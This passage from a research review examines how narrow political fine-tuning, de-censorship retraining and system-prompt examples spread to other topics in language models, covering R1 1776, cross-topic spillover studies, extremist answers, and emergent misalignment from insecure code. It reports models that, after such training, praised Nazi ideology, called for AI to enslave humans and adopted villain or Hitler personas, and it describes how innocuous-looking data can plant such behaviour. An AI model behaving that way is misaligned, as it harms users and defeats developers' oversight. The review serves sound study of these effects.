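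Outside tests confirm that the retraining reduced censorship. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues gave it. They also compared the accuracy of its answers with R1's on 600 of the prompts. One model judge rated R1's answer more accurate in 62.5 percent of cases, and another did so in 58 percent. In one example, R1 1776 called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democracy manifesto. A judge marked these claims as invented and noted that Qin had only signed the manifesto.

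The R1 answers that won the accuracy comparison were apparently ones the researchers had obtained by getting around the model's censorship, so the test compared the two models' uncensored answers about China. The researchers were also promoting their workaround as an alternative to Perplexity's retraining, which gave them a reason to look for faults in R1 1776. Since the judges only picked the better answer in each pair, the results don't show how many errors either model made.

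If the finding is right, the retraining removed the censorship but made the model somewhat less accurate. The errors are about China, which the steering targeted, so they aren't strictly spillover. But they suggest that a model trained to speak freely about a subject may also become more likely to make things up about it. Whether this extends to other subjects is unknown.

A second outside test found that the old behavior could return. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, it answered questions on sensitive Chinese topics. They then tested an 8-bit version, in which the parameters are rounded to save memory. Rounding is a routine way to cut costs and has no political purpose, but the 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision model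 answered, and gave a standard refusal to a question about Tiananmen Square.

The problem also reached paying customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company's service for developers had been running a rounded version of the model, although the company had evaluated the full-precision one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. The retraining had evidently not erased the censorship from the weights, and the small changes from rounding were enough to bring it back.

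In the same study, R1 1776 still refused requests involving weapons, self-harm and fraud, which offers some reassurance that the retraining had not simply taught it to answer everything. But the published comparison lists the refusals of the 8-bit version. That version had recovered its political censorship and might have recovered other refusals too, so the full-precision model still needs the same check.

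Of these cases, R1 1776 is still the best candidate for de-biasing without wider side effects. Its behavior on the targeted topics changed almost completely, its math and reasoning held up, and no outside test has found extremist answers. But hardly anyone seems to have looked for them, and the evidence on its accuracy is unfavorable.

### What can uncontrolled cases establish?

Gemini's images show that steering meant for everyday requests can produce falsehoods in situations the developer overlooked, but they don't show how often this happens. A company that adjusts its chatbot's politics without incident rarely makes the news, so a collection of famous failures would make steering look riskier than it is. On the other hand, subtle spillover may also go unreported. Nobody would have noticed slightly weaker code for Tibetan customers without running thousands of prompts.

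The cases are also a poor guide to whether one political direction is riskier than another. Google's tuning promoted diversity, DeepSeek's training favored a government and Perplexity's retraining opposed that government's censorship. But the products, training methods and tests also differed, and any of these could explain the different outcomes.

Unlike the models in the other two cases, R1 1776 and its starting model, R1, are both free to download, so researchers could give CrowdStrike's coding prompts to both. If the Tibet effect appeared in R1 but not in R1 1776, that would be evidence that political training caused it, although Perplexity's retraining might have changed the model's coding in other ways. Researchers could also ask both models about taxes, abortion and immigration to see whether retraining on 40,000 answers about China had unintentionally changed the model's positions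 on those issues.

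## Does training on one political topic change a model's views on others?

Researchers have fine-tuned other models on answers about a single political subject and compared their opinions before and after on subjects that the training left out. In most of these experiments, the model's opinions on those subjects also changed.

### Six topics, each answered from the left and the right

Chen and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment of this kind in 2024. Their dataset, IdeoINST, contains about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions, starting from Pew Research Center survey items. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, and was told not to name the leaning.

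The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They trained each version on about 1,000 answers about one topic, all leaning either left or right. With six topics and two directions, they made twelve versions of each model. They asked every version about all six topics and calculated S, the score described earlier, which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about immigration also moved its answers on the economy far to the right. Before training, 87 percent of its answers on the economy leaned left and 9 percent leaned right, so S was −0.78. Afterward, 13 percent leaned left and 75 percent leaned right, so S was +0.62. The shift was +1.40, out of a possible 2. Left-leaning training moved both models left, though on several topics they had little room to move further.

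Llama-2-7B moved less, and not always in the intended direction. Training on the same right-leaning immigration answers shifted its score on the economy by +0.48, but its score on guns went from −0.06 to −0.25. The share of right-leaning answers about guns fell from 46 to 27 percent, and neutral answers mostly replaced them.

Some questions concern two topics. Training on a question about whether immigrants lower wages, for example, would teach the model something about both immigration and the economy. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check every training question against the five other topics, and they removed any question related to one of them.

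The filter checked the questions but not the answers. GPT-4 was instructed to write answers that "subtly convey the principles and values" of one side, and such principles apply to more than one topic. One sample answer about racial inequality recommends focusing on individual responsibility and merit, which could equally be an argument about welfare. Training a model on a thousand answers like this exposes it to a general political outlook, even if every question is about race. This makes the spread to other topics less surprising, but an owner who trained a model on such answers would still have to deal with that spread.

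The size of the shifts also depends on the researchers' prompt, which asked for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology" and included neutral as an option. The scores therefore measure which side a model took when told to state a position. A user who asks how tariffs work might notice a much smaller change.

### Could the shift come from the test or from training in general?

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the fine-tuned models might only have picked up phrases that GPT-4 classifies as partisan. To check, Chen and colleagues gave the models the political compass test, a set of 62 statements written by people, and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet judge the responses. All 24 fine-tuned versions moved in the intended direction. The right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5 moved by between 0.63 and 0.89, and those of Llama-2-7B by between 0.03 and 0.34.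 The compass covers many subjects, including some from the training, so the result is stronger evidence that the shift wasn't an artifact of GPT-4's judging than that it spread between topics.

Fine-tuning can also change scores on such tests even when no one is trying to slant the answers. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on eight datasets for ordinary tasks such as summarization and question answering. Some of the datasets contained strongly political text. Both the fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt significantly affected the models' political scores.

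A general disturbance from fine-tuning can't explain most of what Chen and colleagues found. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the models on answers to the same questions, and the two sets moved in opposite directions. If fine-tuning had merely disturbed the models, both sets should have moved the same way.

### How much slanted data does it take?

Chen and colleagues tested smaller amounts of data only on Llama-2-7B, using answers about gender and sexuality. Training on 100 left-leaning answers brought the model's scores on the economy and race close to −1, while training on 100 right-leaning answers moved both clearly to the right. On immigration, where the model began close to neutral, 100 left-leaning answers moved its score to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning answers hardly changed it. So 100 examples can be enough to shift a model's views on other topics, depending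 on the topic and the direction.

The researchers also mixed 1,000 slanted answers into a general training set of about 52,000 examples, making about 2 percent of the total slanted. Llama-2-7B still shifted substantially on other topics. The general set itself moved the model somewhat to the left, so the appropriate comparison is with a model trained only on that set. The result shows that a large amount of ordinary material doesn't cancel out 1,000 slanted answers, but it doesn't show what 20 slanted answers in a set of 1,000 would do.

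In a comparison of four models, GPT-3.5's views were the easiest to shift and those of the much older GPT-2-XL were generally the hardest. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible. The evidence is thin, because the models differ in more than size and OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-3.5. Llama-2-13B also shifted less than the smaller Llama-2 model, which the researchers attribute to the larger model leaning further left to begin with.

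Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used IdeoINST to fine-tune four newer open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report that training on one political topic again shifted the models' views on others, and they trace this to groups of neurons that affect views on several topics. This extends the finding to newer models, but not to new training data.

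### From tax policy to criminal justice

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 questions on economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had a language model answer each from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. The answers are in academic prose and contain no slurs or conspiracy theories. The researchers used keyword filters and manual review to keep out other subjects, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

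A model judge scored answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers averaged the shifts over the questions in each category. A positive shift here means a move to the left, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' scale, and the whole scale is only half as long. The shifts on the ten political categories outside economics were:

| Category | After right-leaning economics | After left-leaning economics |
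|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 |

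All twenty shifts are statistically distinguishable from zero. The order of the categories is less reliable. When the researchers measured the right-leaning model again for other comparisons, its shift on the environment was −0.32 in one and −0.22 in another.

The effect also spread to everyday subjects such as vacation planning and food, and to literal directions. When asked questions such as which way to turn at a fork, the starting model chose right over left 44.5 percent of the time, the right-leaning economics model 49 percent, and the left-leaning one 36.1 percent. Neither changed its preference between east and west, so at least part of the spread seems to follow associations between words.

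The models hardly changed on the 46 apolitical questions, but this was a fairly easy test to pass. An answer about jigsaw puzzles gives a judge little political content to score, so it would probably score near the middle of the scale even if the model had become worse at answering. The left-leaning and right-leaning models moved in opposite directions, which is stronger evidence that the slant of the training answers caused the shift.

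Putting the examples in a prompt instead of training on them limited the spread to other topics when the examples leaned right, but much less when they leaned left. Graham and colleagues placed five of the economics answers in GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to apply the same perspective and values to all topics. The right-leaning examples moved the model right by 0.21 on new economics questions, nearly as much as fine-tuning did (0.26). On criminal justice, they moved it slightly left, by 0.07, while fine-tuning moved it right by 0.28. Left-leaning examples in the prompt produced most of the shift on other topics that fine-tuning did.

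### The same models on different tests

Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison without a judge, using 159 questions that forced a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The right-leaning economics model chose the left-leaning option 23 percent of the time, and the left-leaning model chose it 84 percent of the time. On criminal justice, the figures were 26 and 100 percent. This gap is wider than the judge's scores suggest, probably because a forced choice leaves no room for a balanced answer, so a model that leans only slightly to one side can still choose that side nearly every time.

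The effect looks much smaller on OpinionsQA, a benchmark built from 1,506 Pew survey questions. The score is the closeness of the model's answers to those of Democrats minus their closeness to those of Republicans. It was +0.05 before training, +0.01 after right-leaning training and +0.07 after left-leaning training. The right-leaning training therefore removed most of the model's lean toward Democrats. These changes are larger than they look because supporters of the two parties answer many survey questions alike, so even a perfect imitation of Democrats would score well below 1.

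The two economics models differed most on guns, where the gap reached 0.24 in the 2020 survey. They gave nearly the same answers on race, automation and trust in science. Economics training seems to have strongly affected views on some political subjects and had little effect on others, which an average over all topics would hide.

Results were weaker when the researchers trained a second model, Google's open model Gemma-3 12B, on the same economics answers. The right-leaning version shifted by only −0.04 and the left-leaning one by +0.09. The balanced version moved further to the right (−0.06) than the right-leaning one did, so the small rightward shift on this measure can't be attributed to the slant of the training answers. The forced-choice results fit the slant better. The starting model picked the left-leaning option 39 percent of the time, the balanced version 32 percent and the right-leaning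 version 21 percent.

Some of the difference between the two models may come from the training. The researchers used LoRA for Gemma, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Longer training and a larger set of added weights each produced bigger shifts, so a weak effect in one setup doesn't show that a model resists this kind of change.

### Music, workplace advice and sports teams

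Training data can shift a model's politics even when it isn't about policy. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers about music. One set favored country music and sounded like a conservative, working-class American, while the other favored pop, indie and hip-hop. The two models moved in opposite directions on all ten political categories. Fifty answers to personnel questions, which described workplace problems in terms of systemic inequality, moved another copy to the left by 0.15 on average. A company could plausibly train a chatbot on such advice without thinking of it as political.

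These answers still express opinions in a recognizable voice. The right-leaning music set, for example, recommends songs for children whose lyrics "aren't filthy." In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) used training answers with almost no opinion or voice. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?", with just a team name. He trained one copy on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South.

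Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative. He had chosen nine political questions in advance, on subjects including abortion, gay marriage, gun rights and the two main parties. The models rated their agreement from 0 to 9, and he recorded the probability of each digit.

Both models changed, but his prediction was wrong. The starting model had put at least 95 percent of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, and they usually resembled each other. Both supported gun rights more than the starting model did, and both supported abortion. Some answers were far from the original. For example, they sometimes rated gay marriage 1 out of 9, while the starting model had rated it 9 with near certainty.

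When Terry asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, many explanations made no sense. Some contradicted the rating, and one, about abortion, read "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." The coastal model was the less coherent of the two. Terry suggests that the wider spread of ratings may largely be noise from a model that has lost some ability to answer consistently. Another possibility is that the models had learned to state preferences, since the starting model usually began by denying that it had any.

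Training a third copy on an apolitical preference, such as favorite colors, would help test these explanations. If its political ratings spread out in the same way, the sports teams would be irrelevant. Terry also trained only one model on each list, so another run might give different results.

His result does not contradict the economics experiments, because a model can infer much more about a political outlook from an argument for lower taxes than from a bare team name. But his result does show why a changed political answer after narrow training isn't enough to establish an ideological shift. Researchers also need to show that the change has a consistent direction and that the model still answers coherently. Graham and colleagues' economics models meet both conditions reasonably well, since their accuracy on grade-school math problems stayed within one percentage point of the starting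 model's.

### Learning the public's answers

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, to match the percentages of Americans who chose each option in Pew surveys. For example, if 54 percent of respondents called education spending a top priority, the model should give that option a probability of 54 percent. Jo fine-tuned it on one topic at a time, such as religion, gender or COVID-19, and measured how far its answers on the other topics were from the public's.

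With one exception, training on any topic brought the model's views closer to the public's on every other topic. The improvement was greatest between related topics. Training on COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on questions about AI and technology companies helped with questions about online dating and social media.

This is weaker evidence that opinions spread between topics than it first appears. Some of the topics overlap, as when questions about religion also mention politics, and Jo did not measure whether the model moved left or right. The model may also have learned to spread its probability across several options instead of favoring one, whatever the topic. In a separate test on a mixture of topics, Jo took the model before fine-tuning and made a single adjustment to how evenly it spread its probability. This reduced the average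 distance from the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.17, compared with about 0.13 after fine-tuning. Some of the improvement across topics could therefore have come without any change in which views the model treats as popular. The stronger gains between related topics are harder to explain this way.

### Which models and methods does the finding cover?

It is well established that fine-tuning a model on consistently partisan answers also shifts its opinions on other topics. Two research groups found this with separately written training data, and it appeared in GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and several open models. The opinions usually shifted in the direction the training answers leaned, and this held with a different judge and in tests without one. Most exceptions were in smaller open models trained on right-leaning answers, such as Llama-2-7B on guns and Gemma-3 in the judge's scores.

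Opinions moved much further in some experiments than in others. GPT-3.5 moved across most of the scale when told to take a position, GPT-4.1 moved about a fifth of the scale in open answers, and Gemma-3 moved less than a tenth. The experiments differ in model, training data and test, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

There is much less evidence about the methods that large developers use. Graham and colleagues note that they tested only standard fine-tuning, on models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to change a model's politics. Developers also train on far more varied material than 200 economics answers. The closest experiment to that is the 2 percent mixture, which Chen and colleagues tried on one small model from 2023.

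The experiments also provide little evidence about system prompts, apart from the few-shot comparison. The Grok prompts of July 2025 can't show whether an instruction about one topic affects a chatbot's views on others, because their political instructions applied to every subject from the start. To measure this, researchers would need to give a chatbot an instruction about one topic, such as immigration, and then ask it about the others.

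## Can measured political training data produce extremist answers?

Graham and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes made claims about race and heredity after training on 200 right-leaning answers about economics. Nothing in their economics training data looked extreme, and the answers passed moderation. A typical right-leaning answer favored taxing consumption over taxing savings and capital. They tested for extremist answers separately from the overall left-right shift because an average over many questions can hide them. A model can move a fifth of the way along a left-right scale and still give only answers that a mainstream politician might give.

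### Prompts that invite extremism

The researchers wrote two sets of 85 prompts. The hard-right set covered race science, antisemitism, white nationalism and hostility to transgender people. The hard-left set covered denial of communist atrocities and support for revolutionary violence. Each model answered every prompt three times, and a model judge, also GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). The table shows the average scores for the economics and music models. "Chatbot tone" means the researchers had rewritten the same economics answers in ChatGPT's usual style.

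| Training answers | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced economics, chatbot tone | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |
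| Country music, conservative voice | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop, progressive voice | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The country-music model scored far higher on the hard-right prompts than any of the economics models. Its training answers were mild, though not academic, and none of the published examples discussed race or religion.

Data that a company might use had similar effects. Sixty-two right-leaning answers about business and finance topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts raised the hard-right score to 0.39. The fifty personnel answers about systemic inequality raised the hard-left score to 0.33 and slightly lowered the hard-right score.

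When asked what it thought about Asian people, for example, the right-leaning economics model wrote that groups differ in behavioral traits that are substantially heritable, and that changing people's environment can do little to equalize their outcomes. The left-leaning model, when asked for the strongest case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it, and that nonviolent movements often win only symbolic gains.

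The left-leaning model had been asked for such an argument, but the question about Asian people was neutral. Many prompts in both sets pushed for an extreme answer, for example by presenting a bigoted claim as a belief the user and the chatbot shared. A high score on these prompts may mean only that the model had become more willing to go along with the user.

### Questions that don't push

To separate the two, Graham and colleagues picked out eight prompts that only asked "What do you think about" a group or topic: Black, Jewish, Asian, white and transgender people, immigrants, gay marriage, and women in leadership. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and the judge marked every answer as extreme or not.

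None of the starting model's 160 answers were extreme. The right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, and the country-music model 51 percent. The rate was zero for the balanced economics model, 1 percent for the left-leaning economics model, and 6 percent for the model trained on pop, indie and hip-hop.

The rate of extreme answers varied widely between questions. The right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 70 percent of the time when asked about Jewish people and 45 percent when asked about Black people, but never when asked about gay marriage or women in leadership. The average is imprecise because there were so few questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 48 percent.

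When the researchers trained a model on the same right-leaning content in a chatbot tone instead of an academic one, the rate of extreme answers fell from 28 to 2 percent. The model trained on business and finance answers reached 8 percent. So the economic opinions alone don't account for most of the extreme answers to these questions. The academic tone seems to have contributed too, perhaps because it took the model further from its usual manner as a chatbot.

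The answers labeled "extreme" also vary widely. The researchers' published examples include the right-leaning economics model's claim that low-skilled immigration lowers wages and costs the government money for decades, and a left-leaning music model's remark that a landlord who lives off inherited property is mostly a parasite. Mainstream politicians make the same claim about immigration, so some of the 28 percent may be ordinary conservative opinion, though the remarks about heredity and race are not.

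The eight questions are also better at detecting right-wing extremism than left-wing extremism. A hard-right model is likely to give extremist answers about ethnic groups, while a hard-left one might give them about landlords, billionaires or revolution. The left-leaning economics model's 1 percent result is therefore weak evidence that its training was safe.

### Loosening or ideology?

Training on right-leaning economics answers raised the model's score on the hard-left prompts by 0.20, about as much as on the hard-right prompts (0.19). If the training had taught the model only a right-wing outlook, the hard-left score should have stayed near 0.11. The effect of the balanced answers is equally hard to explain that way, since they raised the hard-right score to 0.28, the same level the right-leaning answers produced.

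Fine-tuning may instead have made the model less likely to challenge extreme premises from either side. Almost any training data seems to have a little of this effect. A model trained on accurate advice about food safety scored 0.15 on both sets. The scale measures how extreme an answer is but not its direction, so a right-wing tirade in reply to a communist prompt could raise the hard-left score.

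Loosening doesn't explain everything, though. In the chatbot tone, training on right-leaning answers raised the hard-right score by 0.20 and the hard-left score by only 0.03, while training on left-leaning answers did almost exactly the reverse. The models also differed clearly on the eight open questions, to which the balanced model gave no extreme answers. Graham and colleagues repeated the hard-right test, but not the hard-left one, with five answers per prompt. The right-leaning academic model scored 0.40 and the balanced one 0.29, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

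Another of their tests gave evidence against a general loss of caution. They gave the models 40 prompts in which users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly the models pushed back. The right-leaning and left-leaning academic models both scored 0.82, slightly better than the starting model's 0.74. However, the model trained on right-leaning business answers scored worse than the starting model, at 0.51.

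A third possibility is that an incoherent model produces extreme answers by accident, as Terry's sports-team models may have done. This is a poor explanation for the economics models' published answers, which are coherent arguments.

Loosening and the political slant of the training data probably both contributed. Loosening probably accounts for much of the rise in extremist answers to prompts designed to elicit them, especially after training in an academic tone. The slant better explains the extremist answers that models gave to other prompts.

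### The same examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues put five of the economics answers in GPT-4.1's system prompt and averaged the results over five random selections of answers. These examples produced most of the shift on economics that fine-tuning did, but their effect on other topics depended on which way they leaned. Across the ten other political categories, right-leaning examples moved the model only about 0.01 to the right and left-leaning examples moved it 0.15 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it 0.21 in either direction.

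The researchers tried to improve the prompts by putting the examples into the conversation as earlier exchanges and by replacing the original answers with ones written by the fine-tuned model. Neither change made much difference. They also tried prompting with a description of a market-minded economist. This moved the model further right on economics questions than fine-tuning had, but on other subjects it changed the tone more than the substance.

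The extreme answers mostly disappeared when examples were placed in the model's prompt instead of being used for fine-tuning. A conference poster by Graham and colleagues reports that few-shot prompting is "not enough to induce extreme outputs." Their tables of extremity scores cover only the starting model and the fine-tuned ones, so the size of the difference is unknown. In a check on other researchers' data, examples of insecure code, which cause emergent misalignment when a model is trained on them, did not cause it when placed in the prompt. Graham and colleagues suggest that prompting can't override a model's safety training.

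A chatbot's owner has reason to change its politics with an instruction rather than training when an instruction is enough. An instruction is less likely to produce extreme answers on other subjects, and the owner can undo it by deleting the text. Training a model only on examples about taxes can change how it talks about race, and the owner may not find out until someone asks about race.

But instructions can cause misbehavior even though they don't change the model's weights. According to xAI, the instructions given to Grok in July 2025 were enough to make it praise Hitler. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful answers in a prompt can also cause broad misalignment in susceptible models when the prompt presents them as behavior to continue, but not when it presents them as evidence to consult. The effect depended on the model and the content. Graham and colleagues presented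 their examples as behavior to continue, so their results may have been tame because the economics answers were mild or because GPT-4.1 was somewhat resistant.

Prompting can also preview the effects of fine-tuning, using less compute. Graham and colleagues found that where the examples in the prompt moved the model on a subject, fine-tuning usually moved it further. It is less informative when prompting doesn't shift the model, because fine-tuning on right-leaning answers also shifted it on subjects, such as criminal justice, where prompting had not moved it to the right.

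### How firm are the extremity results?

Graham and colleagues presented the study at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. All their extremity scores come from versions of GPT-4.1. They apparently did only one training run per dataset, so it's unclear how much the scores would differ in a second run. They repeated the measurements of ordinary political opinion with Gemma-3, but not the extremity tests. No other group appears to have published a repeat of those tests.

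GPT-4.1 also judged answers from models derived from itself. Its yes-or-no verdicts matched its scores on the longer scale 92 percent of the time, but this shows only that the judge was consistent. The researchers read every answer it had marked as extreme on the eight open questions and largely agreed. This check could catch false alarms, but not extreme answers that the judge missed.

False alarms have been a problem in related work. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, describes small Qwen models trained on ordinary, harmless datasets. They appeared to have become misaligned on the usual automated test, but the researchers read the answers and found that the test had counted several kinds of response that weren't misaligned. They say the overcounting doesn't invalidate their own results.

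Other experiments suggest that the spread of harmful behavior is limited. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers trained models on bad data, then compared the original model's internal activity on each test prompt with its activity on the training prompts. The less similar the activity, the less harmful the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of about −0.73 across twelve settings. That data wasn't political, but *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a comparable pattern after training on liberal and conservative conversations. The political shift was weaker on questions less like the training material, though it still affected a task that tests for gender bias.

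Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that a trained persona also spreads more to other subjects when the model shows it more often on the subject used in training. Roughly the same curve fitted Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. If this holds for politics, an owner who trains a model harder to get the intended slant should also expect more of that slant on other subjects.

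These regularities are consistent with the economics results. Tax policy may seem to a person about as unrelated to gay marriage as to a chatbot's views on Jewish people, but the model's internal measure of similarity may be quite different.

### Harmless facts that evoke a persona

Training data can change a model's behavior broadly without containing any political opinion. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models on small sets of plain facts. One set consisted of outdated bird names. Terry notes that the model trained on it acted as if it were living in the 19th century, even when it wasn't discussing birds.

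Another of their datasets, which is closer to the Grok episode, contained 90 personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each was harmless, and none identified him on its own, but the model trained on all of them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The researchers chose the details to point to one man, as someone trying to sabotage a model might, which an owner adjusting a chatbot's answers on taxes would not be doing.

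The economics answers suggest a type of person rather than a specific individual, and the models seem to have filled in other views such a person might hold. On their poster, Graham and colleagues write that the models appeared to adopt specific personas based on the data instead of becoming purely right-wing. For example, a model trained to sound like a snobbish lover of classical music denied that social acceptance or surgery could change a person's sex, but its answers on the environment moved slightly to the left. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

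Such effects are difficult to foresee by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behavior that training on each would cause. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A leading language model scored 86 percent on the same datasets. The datasets came from a search for data with surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary political training data may be easier to predict. Even so, finding nothing objectionable in a manual review of economics answers is weak evidence of how a model trained on them will answer questions about race.

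## Why does narrow training spread?

In the best-known case of narrow training changing a model broadly, the training involved computer code, not politics. Most explanations of spillover were developed to explain that case, so they have to be checked separately against political data.

### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, without mentioning security, and the answer was code with a security flaw and no comments or explanation. The researchers first reported this experiment in a February 2025 preprint and added more experiments for the *Nature* version.

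As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A model judge scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the starting model gave none. In some answers, the fine-tuned model asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in others it offered illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology.

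The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Most of Graham and colleagues' political results also come from GPT-4.1, so those results may overstate how far political training would spread in other models.

Fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause misalignment, since models trained on secure code for the same kind of tasks did not become misaligned. The misalignment is also different from a loss of refusals. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests helped users who asked for something harmful, but they didn't give malicious answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models could give such answers, even though they usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

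Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned," had it continue number sequences, and then deleted the instruction and trained a fresh copy on 14,927 of the sequences. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. The new copy also gave misaligned answers, while training on sequences from a model without the evil instruction had almost no such effect. The misaligned answers came mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code. A test that looks nothing like the training data may therefore miss some of the spillover.

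More recent work has found high rates of misaligned answers with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models narrowly trained in medicine, finance or sports on 168 prompts from outside those subjects, with eight answers to each prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time.

### The same code, requested for teaching

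In the most informative control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to use in teaching. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content alone. Giving flawed code to a teacher who wants to demonstrate the flaw is helpful, but slipping it to a user who expects a working program looks malicious.

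The journal's referees disagreed about this interpretation. In the *Peer Review File*, one calls the control "striking" and takes it as evidence that fine-tuning, loosely speaking, infers the motives behind an answer and strengthens them. Another objects that this treats the model too much like a person. The explicit request may have been a strong cue of a harmless context, which kept the training from affecting anything else. Researchers could test these two readings by asking the model unrelated questions in a classroom setting. If it became malicious there, the request had only tied the bad behavior to one context.

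On either reading, the user's request can change what a model learns from an answer. An owner who wants to change a chatbot's politics could test this easily. Suppose the owner trains it on an essay against wealth taxes. If the user had asked what the best tax policy is, the essay looks like the chatbot's own opinion. If the user had asked for the conservative case in a school debate, the same essay shows only that the chatbot follows instructions, and a liberal chatbot could have written it too. The effects of training on the debate version should then spread less to other topics. No published study appears to have tested this with political answers. The questions in the economics experiments didn't ask for either side's case, so the slant came entirely from the answers.

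One referee also noted a similarity to Grok's "MechaHitler" posts and wondered whether emergent misalignment had occurred outside the laboratory. If xAI's account is right, though, the posts resulted from Grok's instructions, not its training.

### Personas inside the model

The explanation with the most experimental support involves personas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internals before and after training on insecure code or bad advice. This is the OpenAI research in which a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

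As a language model processes text, each of its internal units produces a number called an activation. One unit's activation is usually hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into features. A feature is a pattern across many units that becomes active on certain kinds of text, such as sarcastic reviews. The researchers trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining.

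They then searched for the features responsible for misalignment:

1. They gave 44 test prompts to the original and fine-tuned models and measured how much the average activity of each feature had changed. One of the prompts asked about the model's political beliefs.
2. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had increased most.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o by adding its pattern to the activations while the model wrote. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than a tenth of the answers incoherent.
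4. They weakened the same features in the misaligned models to see whether the bad behavior decreased.

Strengthening the features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because adjusting a feature that merely accompanied the bad behavior would not have changed the behavior.

The researchers named the most powerful feature "toxic persona." In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comical villain. The change in this feature also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other features involve sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

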